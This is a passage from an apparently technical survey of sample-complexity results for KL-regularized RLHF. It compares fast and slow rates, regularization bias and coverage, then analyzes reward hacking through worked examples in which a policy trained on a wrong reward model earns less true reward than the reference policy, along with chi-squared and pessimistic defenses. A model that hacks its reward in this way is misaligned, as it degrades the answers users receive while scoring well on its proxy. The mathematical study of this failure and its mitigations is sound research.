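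$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*].$$

The right side is proportional to the error in the reward model. With $n$ samples that error is about $1/\sqrt n$, so reaching $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

Zhao and colleagues keep the KL terms. The reward error is $\delta=\hat r-r^*$. Both $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*_\beta$ have the exponential form from the first section, so $\hat\pi\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{\delta/\beta}$. The regularized objective is smooth and peaks at $\pi^*_\beta$, so a small step away from the peak lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the step. Their Lemma 3.9 bounds the regularized gap by $1/\beta$ times the average of $\delta^2$, taken under the optimal policy for some reward between $r^*$ and $\hat r$. The squared error shrinks like $1/n$, so the gap is about $1/(\beta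 n)$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples.

Their algorithm collects comparisons in two batches. The first uses responses from the reference policy and has to be large enough to bring the reward error below about $\beta$ on every response. A policy trained on this batch then gives each response about as often as $\pi^*_\beta$ does, up to a constant factor, and the second batch uses that policy's responses. The batch sizes are of order

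$$\frac{D^2e^{B}\log\mathcal N}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{B}\log\mathcal N}{\beta\varepsilon},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $B$, $D^2$ is a coverage coefficient, and $\mathcal N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the class. The fast rate therefore sets the total only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $\beta/D^2$. Above that, the first batch is the larger one. The factor $e^B$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response nearly always wins, a comparison gives little information about the size of its lead.

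In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learning from comparisons. For $\varepsilon<1/256$ and $\beta<1/4$, every algorithm needs at least about $\log\mathcal N\cdot\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ samples on some problem. The second term applies when $\beta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, because the penalty is then too weak to speed up learning.

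### Where the fast rate stops

A problem with two responses shows both regimes. Suppose the reference policy gives each response half the time, and one of them is better by $d$, but the data cannot tell which. Add up a policy's regularized values under the two possibilities. The rewards cancel and only the KL penalty is left, so the best hedge is to keep the reference policy. Its regularized gap under either possibility is

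$$\beta\log\cosh\frac{d}{2\beta}\approx\begin{cases}d^2/(8\beta)&\text{if }d\ll\beta,\\ d/2&\text{if }d\gg\beta.\end{cases}$$

With $n$ noisy observations, a learner cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. Setting $d$ to that size gives an unavoidable gap of about $1/(\beta n)$ under a strong penalty and $1/\sqrt n$ under a weak one. Liu uses the same $\log\cosh$ formula to prove a lower bound that covers both regimes and the transition between them.

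For $d=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the regularized optimum gives the better response only 52.5% of the time. A learner that chooses each response half the time has a regularized gap of 0.000125, while its true-reward gap to the best policy is 0.005, forty times larger. Not knowing which response is better lowers $J_\beta$ only slightly because even the optimal policy chooses the better response only slightly more than half the time.

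Three 2026 papers analyze both regimes. Ji and colleagues study an online learner that chooses among $m$ responses for $T$ rounds and sees a noisy reward after each choice. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has rarely tried, then plays the regularized optimum for those estimates. After $N$ tries of a response, the squared error in its estimated reward is about $1/N$. Under a strong penalty, the loss per round is proportional to this squared error, so the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of tries. Under a weak penalty, the loss per round is proportional to the error, which is about $1/\sqrt N$, and the total grows as the square root of the number of tries.

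*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed dataset with $S$ prompts and $m$ responses to each. Here $C$ is a coverage coefficient for $\pi^*_\beta$. Liu's learner takes many steps, with effective horizon $H$, and may draw $N$ sample transitions for each state-action pair.

| Work | What it bounds | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | Changeover |
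|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, online | Total regularized regret | $(m/\beta)\log^2T$ | $\sqrt{mT}$ | $\beta\approx\sqrt{m/T}$ |
| Ji and colleagues, offline | Regularized gap | $SmC/(\beta n)$ | $\sqrt{SmC/n}$ | $\beta\approx\sqrt{SmC/n}$ |
| Liu | Regularized gap from the worst starting state | $H^3/(\beta N)$ | $\sqrt{H^3/N}$ | $\beta\approx\sqrt{H^3/N}$ |

All three have lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, with a restriction on the target in Liu's case. In each row, the changeover comes when the gap, or the average regret per round, is about as large as $\beta$. The number of samples needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ is therefore proportional to

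$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}.$$

Suppose that $SmC=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$ in the offline problem. With 100,000 samples, the fast and slow rates both give a gap of 0.1. With ten million samples, the regularized gap falls to 0.001 under the fast rate, whereas the slow rate would give 0.01.

Simulations show the same transition. Ji and colleagues ran an online experiment with four responses, a million rounds and values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2, and recorded the highest regret over many reward settings. Without a penalty ($\beta=0$), this regret grew like $\sqrt T$ after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and it slowed more when $\beta$ was larger. Liu tested a small problem with $H=40$ and found that the gap fell like $N^{-1/2}$ until $N$ reached about $H^3/\beta^2$, and like $N^{-1}$ after that.

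The fast rate also holds when the KL divergence is reversed. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) penalize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ and also get a $1/\varepsilon$ sample requirement for fixed $\beta$. Their lower bounds show that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

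### Competing with the best policy

A developer who cares only about true reward might still hope to use the fast rate by training with a KL penalty and then converting the result. The conversion from the previous section gives

$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{best}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\text{regularized gap}+\beta\log m$$

for $m$ responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The second term bounds the regularization bias.

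With a target of $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.1$ and 1,000 possible responses, bringing the regularized gap down to 0.01 takes about $1/(0.01\times0.1)=1{,}000$ samples. But the upper bound on the bias is $0.1\times\log1{,}000\approx0.69$, which is 69 times the target.

To bring the bound on the bias down to 0.01, the developer has to lower $\beta$ to $0.01/6.9\approx0.0014$. This is well below $\varepsilon$, so the slow rate applies and the requirement becomes $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ samples. The total allowed is then 0.02, with 0.01 for the bias and 0.01 for the regularized gap. To keep the total within 0.01, the developer can allow 0.005 for each, which halves $\beta$ and raises the requirement to 40,000 samples.

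Liu makes this argument explicitly for problems with many steps. The bias there is at most $\beta H\log m$, so the developer needs $\beta\approx\varepsilon/(H\log m)$, which restores the $1/\varepsilon^2$ requirement of ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the worst case, the bound on the bias is not much larger than the bias itself. Suppose one of the 1,000 responses has reward 0.54 and the others have reward 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the regularized optimum gives the good response 18% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.44 below the maximum. If the size of the good response's lead is unknown, $\beta$ must be at most about 0.0023 to guarantee a bias of 0.01 or less in problems of this kind, compared with 0.0014 under the simple bound.

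A better conversion would not help either. In the example with two indistinguishable responses, any policy loses at least $d/2$ in true reward under one of the two possibilities, whatever the value of $\beta$. Since $d$ can be about $1/\sqrt n$, guaranteeing a true-reward gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Ji and colleagues note in their online paper that earlier studies that used KL penalties but measured plain reward were all subject to this limit.

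The same paper warns, as noted in the first section, that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret "might not achieve optimal ordinary cumulative regret." In that section's two-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the regularized optimum's expected reward is 0.55 below that of the best policy. A learner that plays the regularized optimum for a million rounds has zero regularized regret but an ordinary regret of 550,000, compared with about $\sqrt{2\times10^6}\approx1{,}400$ for a standard bandit algorithm.

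In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) prove a $1/\varepsilon$ requirement for Q-learning, which updates its estimates of long-term reward one recorded step at a time. They point out that this does not contradict the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bound for the unregularized problem, because "the learning objective itself depends on the regularization strength." This dependence matters for their simpler algorithm, whose requirement contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $H^2$ keeps this factor bounded, but it also pulls the optimal policy toward the reference policy, which may then meet the target without any data.

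Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, give a similar warning about imitation learning, in which a learner tries to match an expert's demonstrations. They penalize both the policy and a learned reward, and get fast rates in the number of demonstrations and practice episodes. They write that these rates "do not directly imply the same sample complexity for the unregularized objective", since that must also account for the regularization bias. For experts who sometimes vary their actions, the number of demonstrations needed to match their performance on the unregularized objective can still grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

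### When the best response has a clear lead

The worst case relies on rewards that are hard to tell apart. If the best response beats every other by a known margin $\Delta$, the bias shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ falls, as in the results of Müller and Cayci, and a much larger $\beta$ is enough. With 1,000 equally likely responses and $\Delta=1$, the exponential bound brings the bias down to 0.01 at

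$$\beta=\frac{1}{\log(999/0.01)}\approx0.087,$$

about sixty times the value that the simple bound required.

The learned policy also has to be close enough to $\pi^*_\beta$, and a regularized gap of 0.01 does not ensure that. At $\beta=0.087$, a policy with that gap could give bad responses almost 9% of the time. A somewhat lower $\beta$ helps. At $\beta=0.04$, the regularized optimum gives a bad response about once in 70 million samples. The KL divergence heavily penalizes more frequent bad responses, so a regularized gap of 0.005 is enough to keep them below 1%. The fast rate then requires about 5,000 samples, compared with 10,000 at the slow rate.

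The advantage grows as the target $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In general, with $\beta$ near $\Delta/(2\log(m/\varepsilon))$, a regularized gap of about $\varepsilon/2$ is enough, which takes about $\log(m/\varepsilon)/(\Delta\varepsilon)$ samples. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ in the same example, this is roughly 60,000 samples, including the constants in the calculation, compared with a million at the slow rate. But for $\Delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the required $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon$ and the penalty gives no speed-up.

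The fast rates are only partly due to the KL penalty, because a clear margin makes the problem easier for any sensible method. A learner that picks the response with the highest estimated reward makes a mistake only if the estimates are off by about $\Delta/2$, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the amount of data. Liu cites Hu, Kallus and Uehara, who established fast rates under margin conditions for policies built directly from estimates.

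### Measuring true reward against the regularized optimum

Measuring the learned policy's true reward against that of $\pi^*_\beta$, with $\beta$ fixed, removes the regularization bias from the comparison. Even then, the fast rate does not carry over to the gap between the two rewards.

To see why, introduce the error gradually. Let $\pi_t\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{t\delta/\beta}$, which is the regularized optimum at $t=0$ and the learned policy at $t=1$. For any function $f$ of the response, differentiating gives

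$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[f]=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(f,\delta).$$

Setting $f=r^*$ gives the change in true reward, to first order in the error:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\approx\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*_\beta}(r^*,\delta).$$

If the reward model overrates good responses relative to bad ones, the covariance is positive and the learned policy earns more true reward than $\pi^*_\beta$. If the reward model underrates them, the learned policy earns less. With several prompts, the covariance is computed for each prompt and then averaged.

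The KL penalty changes as well. Differentiating $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at $t=0$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*_\beta}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\,\delta\right)=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*_\beta}(r^*,\delta),$$

because $\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $r^*/\beta$ minus a constant. This is the same amount as the change in true reward. The two cancel in $J_\beta$, and the regularized gap contains only the second-order remainder:

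$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi^*_\beta)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*_\beta}(\delta).$$

Liu derives the corresponding variance formula for many steps and compares it with simulations on seven problems. With a million samples for each state and action, the formula and the measured gap agree to within 2.1%.

Since $\delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the learned policy's true reward differs from that of $\pi^*_\beta$ by order $1/\sqrt n$, while the regularized gap is of order $1/n$. The table uses the first section's example at $\beta=0.5$, where $\pi^*_\beta$ gives the better response 45% of the time. The error is in the estimated reward difference between the better and worse responses, which has a true value of 1.

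| Error in the lead | Change in true reward | Change in KL penalty | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+0.1$ | $+0.0498$ | $+0.0523$ | 0.0025 |
| $-0.1$ | $-0.0489$ | $-0.0464$ | 0.0024 |
| $+0.01$ | $+0.004957$ | $+0.004981$ | 0.000025 |
| $-0.01$ | $-0.004947$ | $-0.004922$ | 0.000025 |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data. This smaller error reduces the regularized gap by a factor of a hundred, but the change in true reward by only a factor of ten. The regularized gap also doesn't show whether the true reward rose or fell. The first two rows have nearly equal gaps, although one policy earns about 0.1 more true reward than the other.

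In this example, an error in the estimated lead has the same effect as a wrong choice of $\beta$. The learned policy depends only on the ratio of the estimated lead to $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.45 exactly corrects a 10% underestimate of the lead. The comparator $\pi^*_\beta$ is therefore not hard to beat in true reward. A learner can make up for a small shortfall by training with a slightly weaker penalty, though this increases its KL divergence.

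Averaging over many datasets can also hide the effect. If the reward model's errors average to zero, so does the covariance term, and the expected difference in true reward shrinks like $1/n$. But for a single model trained on one dataset, the difference is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so high-probability guarantees have to allow for a difference of that size.

Pinsker's inequality confirms the order. Let $g$ be the regularized gap and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The previous section derived

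$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\le R\sqrt{\frac{g}{2\beta}},$$

so a gap of order $1/n$ guarantees a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$ or less. The covariance formula shows that this bound can be nearly exact. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $r^*$ is at most $R/2$. Substituting $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)\approx2\beta g$ gives a largest possible first-order change of $R\sqrt{g/(2\beta)}$, the same expression. In the second row of the table, Pinsker's bound is 0.0493 and the actual loss is 0.0489.

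This conversion requires many samples. Guaranteeing a true reward within $\tau$ of that of $\pi^*_\beta$ this way requires a regularized gap $g\le2\beta\tau^2/R^2$, which takes about $R^2/(2\beta^2\tau^2)$ samples at the fast rate. With $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the regularized gap must be at most 0.00002, which takes about 500,000 samples, whereas a regularized gap of 0.01 takes about 1,000.

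The bound is very loose when $\pi^*_\beta$ nearly always gives responses of the same quality, because $r^*$ then hardly varies under that policy and the covariance is close to zero. This happens in the example with a clear margin at $\beta=0.04$. The first-order term matters most when $\pi^*_\beta$ still splits its probability between good and bad responses, as it does at $\beta=0.5$ in the table.

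## What does each guarantee say about reward hacking?

A model that scores well on its reward model may give worse answers than it did before training. Whether a theorem rules this out depends on which gap it bounds, which comparator it uses and how well the data cover the relevant responses. Throughout this section, the true reward belongs to the class that the learner fits, so the reward model is wrong only because the data are finite, and more comparisons would correct it.

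### A definition with a threshold

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when the reward used in training, called the proxy, correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, but the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

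The correlation condition excludes proxy rewards that were never reasonable. Training on the negative of the true reward also produces a bad policy, but nobody would call that reward hacking. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally, but the correlation may not hold under driving that no person would attempt.

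A policy counts as hacking the reward only if its true reward falls below the starting policy's, so a mediocre result does not qualify. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same definition. This definition distinguishes hacking from overoptimization. If true reward rises from 0.25 to 0.47 during training and then falls to 0.43, the policy is overoptimized but has not hacked the reward, because its true reward is still above 0.25.

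### A small regularized gap excludes hacking

The reference policy pays no KL penalty, so $J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The regularized optimum scores at least as high as any other policy under $J_\beta$. If the learned policy's regularized gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=J_\beta(\hat\pi)\ge J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-\varepsilon\ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\varepsilon,$$

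and moving the penalty to the other side gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The learned policy's true reward can therefore be at most $\varepsilon$ below the reference policy's, and it must be higher if the learned policy has moved far from the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a divergence of 3, it is at least 0.29 higher. A developer can estimate the divergence from samples, but the gap that $\varepsilon$ bounds depends on the unknown true reward, so the value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from a theorem.

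Keeping the reference policy's own regularized gap in the calculation turns the inequality into an identity. Write $g(\pi)$ for the regularized gap of $\pi$. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=g(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-g(\hat\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If a policy has hacked its reward, its regularized gap exceeds the reference policy's by more than $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference. So a policy whose gap is no larger than the reference's has not hacked its reward. But a policy can have a larger gap without hacking, as the policy that always gives the rare good response did at $\beta=0.5$ in the earlier example.

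The training objective does not protect against reward hacking in this way. The same derivation with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$ shows only that the learned policy's estimated reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, which is also true of a policy that has hacked its reward.

### The true-reward gap depends on its comparators

A bound on the true-reward gap rules out reward hacking, which requires $J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon$, if the reference policy is among the comparators. It also does so if some comparator is known to earn at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The best possible policy meets this condition by definition, and $\pi^*_\beta$ meets it because $J(\pi^*_\beta)\ge J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)\ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

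Guarantees against other comparators may not rule out reward hacking. In the first section's example, the reference policy gives a response worth 1 with probability 10% and a response worth 0 otherwise. A learned policy that always gives the response worth 0 has a gap of zero against a comparator that does the same, even though true reward has fallen from the reference policy's 0.1 to 0.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem because their bound holds for every comparator at once. The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, the lowest possible, so it takes the least data to match.

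### Coverage and empty guarantees

A theorem can bound the right quantity and still fail to rule out reward hacking, because the bound may be larger than the whole range of rewards. The size of the bound depends largely on coverage. The coverage coefficient from the first section, written $C^\pi$ from here on, is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. Ji and colleagues use the largest value of this ratio instead of its average.

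Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and a new policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise copies the reference policy. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08. But the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's reaches 10,000 for that response, and averages about 101 over responses drawn from the new policy. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons, each with two responses drawn from the reference policy, has only a 0.2% chance of containing that response.

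Under all-policy coverage, the number of samples required grows with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. If the class includes the policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response, that coefficient is a million. Under single-policy coverage, the requirement depends only on the comparator's coefficient. Huang and colleagues explain that algorithms that simply maximize the estimated reward usually need all-policy coverage, because the estimate may be too high for responses that are rare in the data, and maximizing it favors the overrated ones.

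Earlier fast rates for the regularized gap had the same weakness. The two-batch method of Zhao and colleagues from the previous section needs the reference policy to cover every policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives the first $1/\varepsilon$ sample requirement for the KL-regularized gap under single-policy coverage. Earlier results under this weaker condition had slower rates.

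### Pessimism

The method behind that result is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of a response in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Ji and colleagues analyze a simple version for a learner that sees noisy rewards. For a response observed $N$ times, the algorithm subtracts

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{4\log(2Sm/\delta)}{N}}$$

from the average observed reward, where $S$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number of responses and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. It then plugs the lowered rewards into the usual exponential formula. With one prompt, four responses and $\delta=0.05$, a response observed 2,000 times loses 0.10 and one observed 20 times loses 1.0, the full range of the reward.

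To see why this removes the need for all-policy coverage, leave out the KL penalty for a moment. Let $\tilde r$ be the lowered estimate, and suppose that it is nowhere above the true reward and nowhere more than $2b$ below it. The learned policy maximizes the expected value of $\tilde r$, so

$$J(\pi^c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^c}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\tilde r]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^c}[r^*-\tilde r]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^c}[b].$$

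Pessimism leaves only the uncertainty about the comparator's responses in the bound. Without it, the bound would also contain $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]$, the average amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the true reward on the learned policy's responses.

Language models have too many possible responses for a counting rule like this one. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead let an adversary choose a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy's responses a low reward. The learner picks the policy that does best against this adversary. They prove a true-reward guarantee, at the slow rate, against any comparator that the data cover.

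They then convert the method into a practical one by adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for giving the preferred responses in the data. Three responses show what the term does. Their true rewards are 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, and the reference policy gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The only comparison in the data prefers $a$ to $b$. The DPO loss is then

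$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)>0$. A policy that splits its answers evenly between $a$ and $c$ is a perfect solution for every $\beta$. It earns 0.5, while the reference policy earns 0.675, so it meets the threshold for hacking. The imitation term favors the policy that always gives $a$.

### How far each penalty lets a policy move

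The KL penalty does limit how much more often a policy can give a response than the reference policy does, but the limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the exponential formula gives

$$\frac{\pi_{r,\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\le e^{R/\beta}.$$

The ratio comes close to this limit when a high-reward response is very rare. For $R=1$, the limit is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 485 million at $\beta=0.05$.

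In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this limit to argue against pessimism. Every policy that could be optimal for some reward function gives each response a probability within a factor $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's, so the data cover all of these policies to that extent. Their algorithm fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and uses it unaltered, yet still achieves the $1/\varepsilon$ sample requirement offline and logarithmic regret online.

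The drawback is that the bounds include the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, greedy sampling has a regularized gap of order $e^{1/\beta}\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$. This falls below 1 only after 220,000 samples at $\beta=0.1$ and nearly ten billion at $\beta=0.05$, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Pessimism replaces the exponential factor with the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*_\beta$. This coefficient can also reach $e^{1/\beta}$, but it is far smaller when the reference policy often gives good responses.

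The same limit reconciles two results on preferences that no reward function can explain, such as cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then an equilibrium policy, one that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data that covers an equilibrium policy is not enough to find one. Every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of two nearly identical problems, however much data it gets. Their result has no KL penalty. Wu and colleagues prove fast rates for such preferences, but their equilibrium includes a KL penalty, which keeps every candidate policy within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy.

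A different penalty tightens the limit considerably. The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

Huang and colleagues penalize the sum of this divergence and the KL divergence. Their algorithm, $\chi$PO, is DPO with one changed line. Where the KL solution makes the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equal to $r/\beta$ plus a constant, the mixed penalty makes $z+\log z$ equal to $r/\beta$ plus a constant. At least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, so its value of $z+\log z$ is at most 1. For every other response the value can be higher by at most $R/\beta$. When $z\ge1$, $z$ is no larger than $z+\log z$, and therefore

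$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\le1+\frac R\beta.$$

For $R=1$ this is 11 at $\beta=0.1$ and 21 at $\beta=0.05$. The two penalties have different units, so using the same $\beta$ for both does not make them equally strong.

The difference arises because the KL penalty's curvature in the ratio $z$ is $1/z$, which shrinks toward zero as $z$ grows, while the $\chi^2$ penalty's curvature is constant. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* shows that penalties with curvature bounded away from zero achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate without requiring pessimism or single-policy coverage, when the gap is measured with the same penalty.

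### Why χ² measures the reliability of a reward model

A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses. The question is how much accuracy survives when another policy chooses the responses. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, let $e(y,y')$ be the error in the estimated difference between two responses, and let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2$ be the average of $e^2$ when both come from the reference policy. The transfer lemma of Huang and colleagues states, up to a constant factor, that

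$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[|e(y,y')|\big]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2}=\sqrt{\big(1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2}.$$

The proof takes one step. Rewrite the average over $\pi$ as an average over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with weight $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average squared weight under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is exactly $C^\pi$. (The constant factor arises because $\chi$PO has no separate reward model whose values the developer can keep within range.)

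The lemma puts a floor under the true improvement:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ge\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]\big)-\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}.$$

Subtracting a multiple of the $\chi^2$ divergence from the estimated reward is a form of pessimism, because the deduction grows with the possible error in the estimate. Huang and colleagues use this to prove their guarantee under single-policy coverage. Their full bound has three terms, and the balance between them determines the best $\beta$.

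The KL divergence cannot protect against reward hacking in the same way. At $\beta=0.05$, the policy described earlier, which gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, has a KL penalty of 0.004. If the reward model overrates that response by 1, the policy gains 0.01 in estimated reward, which is more than the penalty. The $\chi^2$ penalty with the same $\beta$ is 2.5, which far exceeds the gain.

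### Four responses and a wrong reward model

Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a single prompt and four responses, whose probabilities depend on the number of comparisons $n$. For $n=1{,}000$ the reference policy and the two candidate reward functions are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $y_1$ | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
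| $y_2$ | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| $y_3$ | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

With probability $(1-1/1000)^{2000}$, or 13.5%, neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ appears among the 2,000 responses in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may select the wrong one. No algorithm could find $y_1$ in that case. But $y_0$ makes up half the data, so a good algorithm should be able to match the reward of 0.5 earned by always giving $y_0$.

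Assume that the learner picks the wrong reward function and optimizes perfectly. At $\beta=0.05$ the KL-regularized policy gives $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{0.0005\,e^{20}}{0.5\,e^{10}+0.0005\,e^{20}+0.4995}=95.7\%.$$

It gives $y_0$ only 4.3% of the time and earns 0.022, compared with 0.2505 for the reference policy. Both responses in the data, $y_0$ and $y_3$, are less likely than before training. Huang and colleagues connect this to reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

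The learned policy matches the regularized optimum except that the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are swapped, so the regularized gap equals the learned policy's probability of $y_2$ minus its probability of $y_1$, which is 0.957 at $\beta=0.05$. The reference policy's gap is smaller, at 0.372, so the regularized measure detects the failure.

| $\beta$ | True reward, KL penalty | Regularized gap, KL penalty | Regularized gap of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | True reward, mixed $\chi^2$ penalty |
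|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.0006 | 0.031 | 0.282 |
| 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.026 | 0.155 | 0.433 |
| 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.478 |
| 0.07 | 0.221 | 0.558 | 0.258 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.957 | 0.372 | 0.497 |
| 0.005 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.476 |

At $\beta=0.15$, despite the wrong reward model, the KL-regularized policy gives $y_0$ 94% of the time and earns nearly twice as much as the reference policy. Hacking begins as $\beta$ falls to about $1/(2\log n)=0.072$. The wrong reward favors $y_2$ over $y_0$ by a factor of $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which at this point offsets $y_2$ being a thousand times rarer. With the mixed $\chi^2$ penalty, reward doesn't drop suddenly, and the policy earns more than the reference policy in every row, including the last, where the KL-regularized policy earns nothing.

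The offline bound of Ji and colleagues could not have guaranteed the good result at $\beta=0.15$, where the regularized optimum gives $y_1$ about 53 times as often as the reference policy does. With a coefficient of 53, four responses and 1,000 samples, the bound is about 0.46 before constants, although it applies to a learner that sees rewards rather than comparisons. The reference policy's gap is only 0.155, so the bound does not rule out hacking. At $\beta=0.05$ the coefficient is about 1,900 and the bound is 2.8, which is more than the range of rewards.

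### A construction that defeats every β

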